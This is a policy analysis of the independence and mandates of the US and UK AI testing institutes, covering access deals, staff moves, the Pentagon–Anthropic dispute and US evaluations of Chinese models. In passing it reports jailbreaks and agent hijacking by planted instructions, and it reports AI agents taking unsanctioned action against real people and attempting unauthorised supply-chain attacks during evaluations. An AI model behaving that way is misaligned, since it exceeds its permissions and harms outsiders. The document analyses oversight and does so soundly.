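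In China and France, the state has invested directly in AI developers. Investment companies owned by the Chinese cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put roughly 1.8 billion yuan (about $250 million) into Zhipu, now Z.ai, in March 2025. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own models and also helps to assess models as a member of the association that represents China in dealings with foreign safety institutes.

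France's state investment bank, Bpifrance, owns shares in Mistral, the country's leading AI developer. The armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the company in January 2026. One of the two offices that steer France's AI evaluation institute is the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise, which exists to help French business.

### Testing by agreement

Britain has dealt with testing, sales and investment in the same documents. It signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, Cohere (a Canadian developer) in June, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. The government announced Anthropic's memorandum on the day it renamed its testing institute, UK AISI, and the company agreed to explore how Claude could improve public services. OpenAI's memorandum covered both possible investment in data centres and sharing technical information with UK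 AISI.

None of these documents is legally binding. In *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's director, Beaumont (2025), writes that the memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all include commitments to work with the institute. Google DeepMind also agreed to a research partnership with shared data and joint publications. A dispute over a test could now harm talks about a data centre, or vice versa.

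The American agreements focus more narrowly on testing. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it evaluate models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. Developers may give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Only the developer can supply such a version of a closed model.

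Some firms also help to write the tests. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's work with the American institute to develop evaluation frameworks, datasets and working procedures. Microsoft's engineers may know where a model is likely to fail, but they might also, perhaps without noticing, steer the work away from questions whose answers would embarrass the company.

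### The fear of losing access

Voluntary access gives an evaluator a reason not to offend the firm whose consent it needs. Suppose a British evaluator has written a harsh paragraph about a model. The developer has made no threat, but its next model is two months away and no law requires it to share that one. The evaluator may decide, perhaps correctly, that testing the next model is worth softening the paragraph, but readers abroad will see only the softened version.

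Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that independent evaluation today relies on the goodwill of a few companies. They cite reports that developers have withheld details of their models and set very short deadlines. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like privileges, but disputes over publishing the findings soon followed.

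Contracts between AI developers and evaluators usually stay private. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers write separate terms for each assessor and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of work that draws on confidential information. In a rare disclosure of such terms, METR, an American non-profit evaluator, said in August 2025 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report on GPT-5. Government institutes may have negotiated better terms, but outsiders generally can't check.

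Some evidence suggests that firms tolerate criticism. Beaumont reports that UK AISI's attacks on the biological safeguards of OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of weaknesses, including new "universal jailbreaks", methods that defeat a model's refusals across many requests. Both companies kept working with the institute. Beaumont attributes this to the rigour of its evaluations. A director has every reason to give that explanation, but the companies did continue to give the institute access.

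But the companies could fix these faults before criminals found them, so the institute was helping them. A finding that a model is too dangerous to release would harm a developer far more, and would better test how firms react to bad news.

### Staff who move between firms and institutes

The people who understand frontier models best have mostly worked for the firms that build them. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic after leaving in 2025. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was director of CAISI for only four days before officials reportedly pushed him out. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the British institute, became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025, though he said he would give the money to charity and the rules barred him from lobbying ministers for either company.

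An evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer, or who has friends there, may give it the benefit of the doubt. A former employee might be unusually hard on an old employer or its rivals. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for anyone who moves between auditing and industry, in either direction. A public institute would lose some of its best applicants because of the waiting period, since it can rarely match the firms' salaries.

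### What research on auditors shows

Psychologists have studied this kind of conflict of interest mostly in company auditors, who check the accounts of the firms that pay them. In 2002 Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment in which professional auditors judged ambiguous accounts. Some imagined that the company had hired them, and others imagined that they worked for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company were on average 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed accounting rules.

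Fear of losing a client can't explain that gap, because the clients were imaginary. In later experiments, Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Bazerman asked people who had advised one side in the sale of a company to estimate its value privately. The estimates still favoured the side they had advised, even though people were paid for accuracy. People seem to convince themselves of a favourable view and then report it sincerely, so telling evaluators to be honest would do little to reduce this bias.

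An experiment on risk assessments of offenders is closer to AI testing. In 2013 Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' risk of violence or reoffending, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution gave higher scores. The gap was wider on the scale that left more to the scorer's judgement than on the one built mainly from facts such as age and past convictions. If AI evaluators are similar, bias should affect uplift studies and the interpretation of results more than tests with a clear pass or fail.

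The best evidence from real inspections comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, it is unclear how much each contributed.

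Auditors don't always yield to financial pressure, though. In 2002 Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K.R. Subramanyam studied American companies in financial trouble and found no sign that auditors who earned more from selling a company other services were less willing to warn that it might fail. The auditors had reputations to protect and could expect lawsuits if they stayed silent.

Unlike all of these auditors, AI institutes get their funding from governments, not from the firms they test. A developer can't cut an institute's budget, but it can deny the institute access to its next model, which may matter as much to people whose work depends on that access. Institutes also have a reputation to lose, but they have little reason to fear a lawsuit from a foreign government that relied on a lenient report.

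### How the Pentagon turned on Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 fits badly with the idea that governments protect their national champions. The US military had used Claude since 2024 and had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The Pentagon then insisted on the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, which it believed Claude couldn't yet carry out reliably.

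On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude because the military needed the model so badly. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed its chief executive about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

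The designation rested on a four-page memorandum warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, not on a test that Claude had failed. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not access a model once it was running on military systems. The judge also noted that the government's file did not discuss why the Pentagon's own testing would miss hidden biases. On 27 August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it, and set aside the designation made under a 2010 law against sabotage by adversaries.

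A month later the government won a parallel case over Hegseth's exclusion of Anthropic under a broader 2018 law. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever their motive, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation. The dissenting judge thought the law required deceptive intent. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

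On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, but it had not decided by 20 November.

The courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive, but either way, a government used its security powers against one of its own leading firms over terms of use, without pointing to a failed test. A foreign government would have been wrong to read the label as a technical warning about Claude. The US government's lawyers conceded in California that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

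U.S. agencies didn't act in concert, either. In May, while the Pentagon was defending the designation, a Commerce Department spokesperson told Axios that CAISI's partnership with Anthropic was "ongoing". The National Security Agency had reportedly begun using the company's Mythos model in April. In June, Commerce used export controls against Anthropic's newest models, so the company could hardly count on special protection from the department that tests its models.

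A state that relies on foreign evaluators should therefore watch for political as well as national favouritism. An American evaluator under pressure might treat developers on good terms with the White House more leniently than those that aren't. Comparing American models with Chinese ones would not reveal this. The dispute offers no evidence that CAISI marked Claude down, but it shows CAISI's staff and other developers what can happen to a firm that defies the administration.

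### Has anyone caught a government altering a result?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of a government institute changing the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation to help or harm a firm. The closest known episodes are different. In April 2025, Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 model in a public chatbot ranking and released a different version, but in that case the developer misled people, not a government evaluator. WIRED reported in 2025 that NIST had left a study of attacks on AI models unpublished at the end of the Biden administration, partly for fear of clashing with the incoming one, but nobody alleged that NIST had altered the findings.

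This clean record is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, public information rarely shows "whether negative findings were softened or withheld". Congressional investigators needed internal emails to find out how FAA managers had treated Boeing. To show that an AI result had been distorted, someone would need an earlier draft, a witness from inside the institute or a second evaluator with equal access to the same model version.

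The contracts, investment pledges and voluntary agreements are much easier to establish, and they justify asking for safeguards without accusing anyone. The easiest safeguard would be for institutes to publish the terms on which they test. A state that relies on their tests could then see whether the developer had the right to read the draft report, delay it or remove anything from it.

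## How stable are the mandates of the US and UK institutes?

The American and British institutes have both kept testing for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, so a state that relies on them mainly for those tests has lost little. But both governments have changed their institute's purpose, and neither needed a vote. The American institute has been less stable, with two new names since June 2025 and three heads in 2026.

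### Britain drops "safety"

Rishi Sunak's government founded Britain's AI Safety Institute in November 2023. According to its founding document, the institute planned to test AI systems for dangerous uses such as weapons, harms to society (including biased outputs), weak safeguards, and loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected after the institute was founded, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would gain a team to study criminal misuse, such as fraud and images of child sexual abuse, and would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Kyle said the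 institute's work "won't change".

Ten days later Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on", and that other programmes in his department dealt with bias. He was only partly right, since the founding document had included bias. In the trade press, Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* exaggerated in the other direction, reporting that the institute would drop "the risks of AI" altogether and turn to cybersecurity and crime. But Kyle wrote in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He had also told the institute to test models from any country, open or closed.

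Some research on society continued too. The AI Security Institute later published large experiments in *Science* on how chatbots change people's minds.

AI Now, a research institute often critical of large technology firms, objected to the partnership with the defence laboratory. It saw the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards military and national security uses of frontier AI. Working with military partners may help an evaluator learn more about weapons, but may also give it more reasons for secrecy.

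### An evaluator with a trade brief

The US Commerce Department's original AI Safety Institute had wider interests than its successor. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that in March 2024 the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said it was focusing on reducing the risks of models and on watermarking AI-generated content so that people can tell it from real content.

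The US institute's scope began to shrink before its name changed. WIRED reported in March 2025 that NIST had rewritten its agreement with the institute's outside research partners. NIST removed mentions of "AI safety", "AI fairness" and work on labelling synthetic content, and added a request that partners reduce "ideological bias".

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US institute into CAISI on 3 June 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists its duties, most of which concern testing. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead the government's unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for backdoors and covert foreign influence in the AI systems of "adversaries".

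The last duty on the list requires CAISI to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

Suppose Brazil drafted a law restricting models that give serious help with biological weapons, and cited CAISI's test results to justify it. If the US government considered the law burdensome, CAISI would have a duty to oppose it, and its staff would know this while writing up their findings. The leniency objection starts from the premise that the evaluator's government gains when certain firms do well. Here the government has also made defending those firms' interests abroad part of the evaluator's job.

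Congress has separated promotional and regulatory duties before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. The FAA had a legal duty to promote aviation until 1996, when Congress removed that duty after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida. The FAA approved the 737 MAX two decades later, so removing a promotional duty doesn't guarantee strict oversight.

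CAISI's duty also has an innocent explanation. Governments routinely send technical experts to argue for national interests in standards bodies, and CAISI's staff understand AI testing better than most diplomats. The duty gives the staff a conflict of interest, but there is no public evidence that it has changed a test result.

### Which tests survived

The table compares the two institutes' stated scope after their 2025 renamings with what they had planned to cover before.

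| Risk | UK AISI from February 2025 | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Kept | Kept |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Kept | Kept |
| Loss of control | Kept | Not named |
| Bias | No longer a focus | No longer a focus |
| AI-generated content | Child abuse images added | Watermarking not named |
| Fraud | Added | Not named |
| Backdoors and foreign influence | Not named | Added |

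The tests show a similar pattern. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release on biology, hacking, and software and AI development. When CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025, it still tested hacking, but also compared costs and counted how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives.

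A state that had planned around the institutes' old scope would have found gaps. An election commission that expected American guidance on spotting fake videos would have had to look elsewhere after June 2025, as would a welfare ministry that hoped the UK would check models for bias. But universities and other governments can do much of that work with ordinary public access to a model. Both governments kept their tests for weapons risks, which most states couldn't replace because they need rare expertise and often a version of the model without its safeguards.

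Evaluations of loss-of-control risk are harder to replace, and CAISI's published duties don't mention that risk. The duties could still include it, because "such as" introduces their examples, and in July 2026 the centre's head of AI safety was still Paul Christiano, one of the best-known researchers on the problem. But a state that relies on CAISI can't assume that it covers loss of control.

In November 2026, UK AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI "capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they stressed their uncertainty. Burnham read the passage to MPs, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the institute also warned of "significant limitations"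 in current safety methods.

### Washington's changes of 2026

Collin Burns was CAISI's director for four days in April, and there are two explanations for his departure. A Commerce official said the department had decided to go in another direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). MeriTalk says the Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic.

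The waiting period that Brundage and colleagues recommend might also have ruled Burns out. But Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time. If the Post is right, the White House may have been punishing Burns for a connection with an unpopular firm as much as guarding against a conflict of interest.

His replacement, Chris Fall, came from the Commerce Department and had earlier worked for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. The department confirmed on 20 July that Fall was resigning after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that an official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary, and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In early November the post was still empty, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was filling in.

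By then CAISI had lost influence over the decisions that its tests were supposed to inform. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models a few days before the government restricted them in June, but the results had little influence on that decision, and presidential aides and business leaders had more. Transformer is a news site whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds AI safety research, so the site probably favors a stronger testing body.

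A presidential order that month gave the design of classified tests to the National Security Agency, the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency. The Commerce Department has only a consultative role in designing them, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. A state that had relied on CAISI as the American government's evaluator now had to follow several bodies, some of which work in secret.

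The second new name probably made the least difference. In late September President Trump said he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence", according to *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (IANS, 2026). The federal government then adopted the term "super intelligence", according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). By 12 October CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The name matches the president's new vocabulary and doesn't appear to have come with a new list of duties.

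The reporting lines changed more. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

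On 8 November the Associated Press reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics told the AP they feared that the government might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, though the story gave no example of an altered finding. Kratsios co-signed the administration's 2025 plan for winning the global AI race, so at least one of the centre's new supervisors has a political interest in how American models perform.

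CAISI also has little money. The Associated Press put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. In July, Transformer had estimated CAISI's budget at about $15 million, because it included half of a two-year government loan, and UK AISI's at almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. Transformer also found that UK AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff.

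That difference may explain some of the results. In the documents they published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with finding none. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests that at least one developer doesn't see a stronger tester as a threat.

### Britain reorganises too

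In July 2026, Burnham broke up the technology department that had housed UK AISI and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. According to *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026), the Cabinet Office also took charge of AI strategy and of getting civil servants to use AI. The institute therefore still shares a department with officials whose job is to promote AI.

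Its leaders have changed as well. Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. By November 2026 the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, stepped back to become vice-chair at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

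None of these changes seems to have followed a dispute over a firm or a test, and the government has kept funding AI testing. The November 2026 budget provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which doesn't specify the institute's share.

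Britain also presents the institute as a service to other countries. Its official purpose is to give governments scientific knowledge about the dangers of advanced AI, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page. On 30 November Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries and asked it to prepare international standards for the G20 to discuss. A state that relies on the institute should find this more reassuring than a duty to resist foreign regulation, but a later prime minister could withdraw the offer.

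### What the law guarantees

Neither institute has a secure legal basis. UK AISI can't compel firms to share models, and giving it that power would require legislation (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Because it depends on firms' goodwill, a White House request to developers was able to interrupt its access for 17 days in September 2026. In November 2024 Kyle had promised a law that would make developers' testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers, but two years later Parliament had not passed one.

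In the United States no law sets out CAISI's duties, and neither federal agencies nor developers have to act on its findings. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June 2026, would write the centre's existing role into law, raise its budget to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Transformer reports that some lawmakers would prefer to house it in a different department, because the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million, but it stalled over a clause overriding state laws.

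Older regulators have much more secure mandates. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical AI as "strong" on accountability. The agency publishes summaries of its decisions, faces congressional oversight and can withdraw a product's authorisation. The rating is one analyst's judgement, but it reflects powers that neither AI institute has. Congress had to pass a law to change how the Federal Aviation Administration delegates its work, whereas Kyle and Lutnick each changed an AI institute's scope with an announcement.

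A statute would make such changes slower and more visible, but not impossible. A British government with a large majority could give UK AISI legal powers fairly quickly, and a later one could remove them just as quickly. Bills are harder to pass in the US, so a statutory mandate there would be harder to get but also harder to repeal.

Countries that rely on these institutes have no say in either process. A country that wrote CAISI's results into its own rules in 2025 would have had no right to object when the centre's reporting lines changed or its publications stopped. It could protect itself by accepting results only for named risks and making that acceptance lapse if the institute's mandate changes.

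### Is the instability as bad as it looks?

Defenders of the institutes can fairly say that testing has changed less than the institutes' names. When CAISI replaced the AI Safety Institute, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie's organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaigns for AI safeguards, so it had little reason to excuse a retreat from them. A year later, two people familiar with CAISI's role told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models as it had under President Biden. This is good evidence that the US has not abandoned testing, but it doesn't help foreign governments that can no longer read the results.

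Both political systems can also correct mistakes. A Conservative government founded the British institute, two Labour prime ministers have kept it, and Burnham publicly credited Sunak with creating it. Trump kept an institute that Biden had created, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing. But these corrections depend on domestic politics, and in November CAISSI still wasn't publishing.

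The best argument for the White House move is that an evaluator needs the attention of powerful people. Some observers told the Associated Press that closer ties to Trump could bring CAISSI prominence and perhaps money. Britain's experience supports this, since Leung advised the prime minister while helping to run an institute that had more influence across government than CAISI did. If CAISSI's warnings persuaded a president to delay a dangerous release, people in Kenya would also be safer.

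The same closeness makes it easier for political staff to see drafts first and ask for changes. UK AISI's independence from Downing Street depends largely on custom, but the institute has published its results and openly told the prime minister that current safety methods may fail. CAISI could earn similar trust by publishing a finding that embarrasses a developer the White House favours.

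## Do evaluators judge domestic and foreign models alike?

The US institute has published far more about Chinese models than about American ones, and some of its summaries are too favorable to American firms. But when other evaluators retested the Chinese models, they mostly got similar scores. The evidence supports a charge of bias in what the institute publishes and how it presents its findings, but gives little reason to doubt its measurements.

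### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.3

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published its first assessment of Chinese models. It compared three models from DeepSeek with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The best American model scored highest on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks.

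The gaps in security were wider. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to be hijacked, meaning that instructions planted by an attacker diverted them from the user's task. CAISI also reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones, and that one American model cost 35% less for similar performance.

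Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek's weakness showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The tests had found weaknesses in particular models, not in foreign AI generally, which for countries such as Kenya and Norway includes American models such as GPT-5.

Eric Hartford, an American developer of open-weight models, called the assessment a political hit piece in a blog post. He argued that CAISI had found no backdoors or spyware, and that it had blurred the difference between sending data to DeepSeek's servers and running a downloaded model on one's own hardware. CAISI doesn't appear to have replied publicly. His point about backdoors is fair, but it doesn't address the findings on jailbreaks and hijacking. Those weaknesses are dangerous even if nobody put them there on purpose.

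In December 2025, CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. CAISI ran eight benchmarks and compared the model with GPT-5, Opus 4 and gpt-oss. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Kimi solved 40% of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 73.5%. CAISI concluded that Kimi was the most capable Chinese model at its release but "still lags behind leading U.S. models".

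CAISI's written summary of Kimi's results is less favorable than the table beneath it. The summary omits that Kimi beat all three American models on one of the two mathematics tests and beat Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions. It also calls Kimi "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, although Kimi scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, and DeepSeek scored 36.7%.

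The next report used more careful methods. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, including two that weren't public, and compared the model with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6. It chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Not all of its findings favored American firms, since it also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

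CAISI turned scores into months by adapting item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has more than ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. Among American models, V4 Pro most resembled GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier.

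In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as capable as OpenAI's six-month-old GPT-5.2. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Opus 4.8.

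CAISI (2026) called GLM-5.2's safeguards and security "mixed". The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but as an agent it never refused to build an attack. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI also tried publicly known hijacking attacks on it, and none worked, a large change from the DeepSeek results ten months earlier.

CAISI published its assessment of the next version, GLM-5.3, on 17 September 2026 and found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which appeared on the website of Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer. In CAISI's assessment, the model scored about 9.8 out of 16 points (61%) on ExploitBench, counting the best of three attempts at each task, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超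 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

### Low scores and high scores can both help American firms

A critic could call CAISI's results biased whether a Chinese model scores low or high. CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek could discourage buyers, since a low score on general ability makes a model look like a poor purchase. Its report on GLM-5.3 could help anyone who wants to restrict that model, because a high score on hacking makes it look like a threat. The scores alone therefore can't show whether CAISI judges domestic and foreign models alike, and evidence about how it ran the tests is more useful.

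Evaluators can also describe the same score in opposite ways. CAISI described GLM-5.2's hacking ability as "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". It could have written that an American model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, was more than twice as good at attacking a browser engine. A government worried about cyberattacks might find that more alarming, although Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview and anyone could download GLM-5.2.

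### What the US institute publishes, and about whom

The table counts reports whose main purpose was to assess named models. The reports come from NIST's list of the institute's publications, plus the Kimi K2 Thinking report, which is on NIST's website but not on that list.

| Period | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Up to May 2025 (AI Safety Institute) | 2: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 | 0 |
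| June 2025 to May 2026 (CAISI) | 0 | 3: DeepSeek, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| From June 2026 (CAISI, then CAISSI) | 0 | 3: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 |

The institute and UK AISI jointly produced the two reports on American models and the one on Kimi K3. The count excludes posts about testing methods and a 2025 post describing the institute's collaboration with OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Associated Press reported that the institute had stopped publishing its assessments, but the stop can't have covered every model. Members of Congress were already asking about it in August 2026, and the GLM-5.3 assessment came out in September. The institute had published no series on American models since becoming CAISI, so there was none to interrupt. But it seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, so the stop may have prevented a series from starting. CAISI still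 issues guidance and is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring uplift.

The imbalance is partly official policy. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, as CAISI explained when it released the DeepSeek results. These reports include scores for American models, but only for comparison with a Chinese one. A foreign official who wants to know what is wrong with GPT-5.5 has to infer it from the comparison columns.

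### What Britain publishes about American models

UK AISI has published evaluations of named American models. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at multi-step simulated cyberattacks. It then reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of those simulations from start to finish. In September it published a finding unfavourable to OpenAI, that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others depend on) in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had.

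In 2026 the institute also disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. A follow-up in October examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack. The disclosure embarrassed both the institute, whose test had affected outsiders, and a developer whose cooperation it needs. It is some of the better evidence that fear of losing access doesn't always stop an evaluator from publishing damaging findings.

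But UK AISI isn't a complete source on American models either. It wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it did not intend to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". The report's charts show the best performance at each date, so a reader can see that models are getting better at hacking, but not whose model is most dangerous.

The titles and summaries of UK AISI's posts name models from Anthropic, OpenAI and several Chinese developers, but none from London-based Google DeepMind. The institute may have had good reasons. Gemini models may not have set records in its cyber tests, or it may have given its findings to the company privately. Still, Google DeepMind is the leading developer with the strongest national connection to Britain, so a critic of the US institute's silence about American firms should ask about this omission too.

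### How bias can enter an accurate report

An evaluator can favour a firm without reporting anything false, most simply by choosing which models to write about. If an institute publishes accurate accounts of Chinese models' faults and nothing on American ones, readers will overestimate the difference between them.

The choice of tests also affects how large a model's lag appears. DeepSeek and CAISI disagreed by about six months over how far V4 Pro lagged, largely because they used different benchmarks. V4 Pro was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on the three mathematics tests, but 39 points behind on CAISI's main hacking test. An evaluator could therefore make the lag look longer or shorter by changing the mix of subjects. CAISI fixed its mix in advance, which is a good protection against picking favourable results but doesn't show that the mix was fair.

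The test of political narratives has a similar limitation. CAISI tested both American and Chinese models, but only for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. In the Kimi report, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when tested in Chinese and 7% in English. A Brazilian official might also want to know how American models describe American foreign policy, and this test can't detect a pro-American slant.

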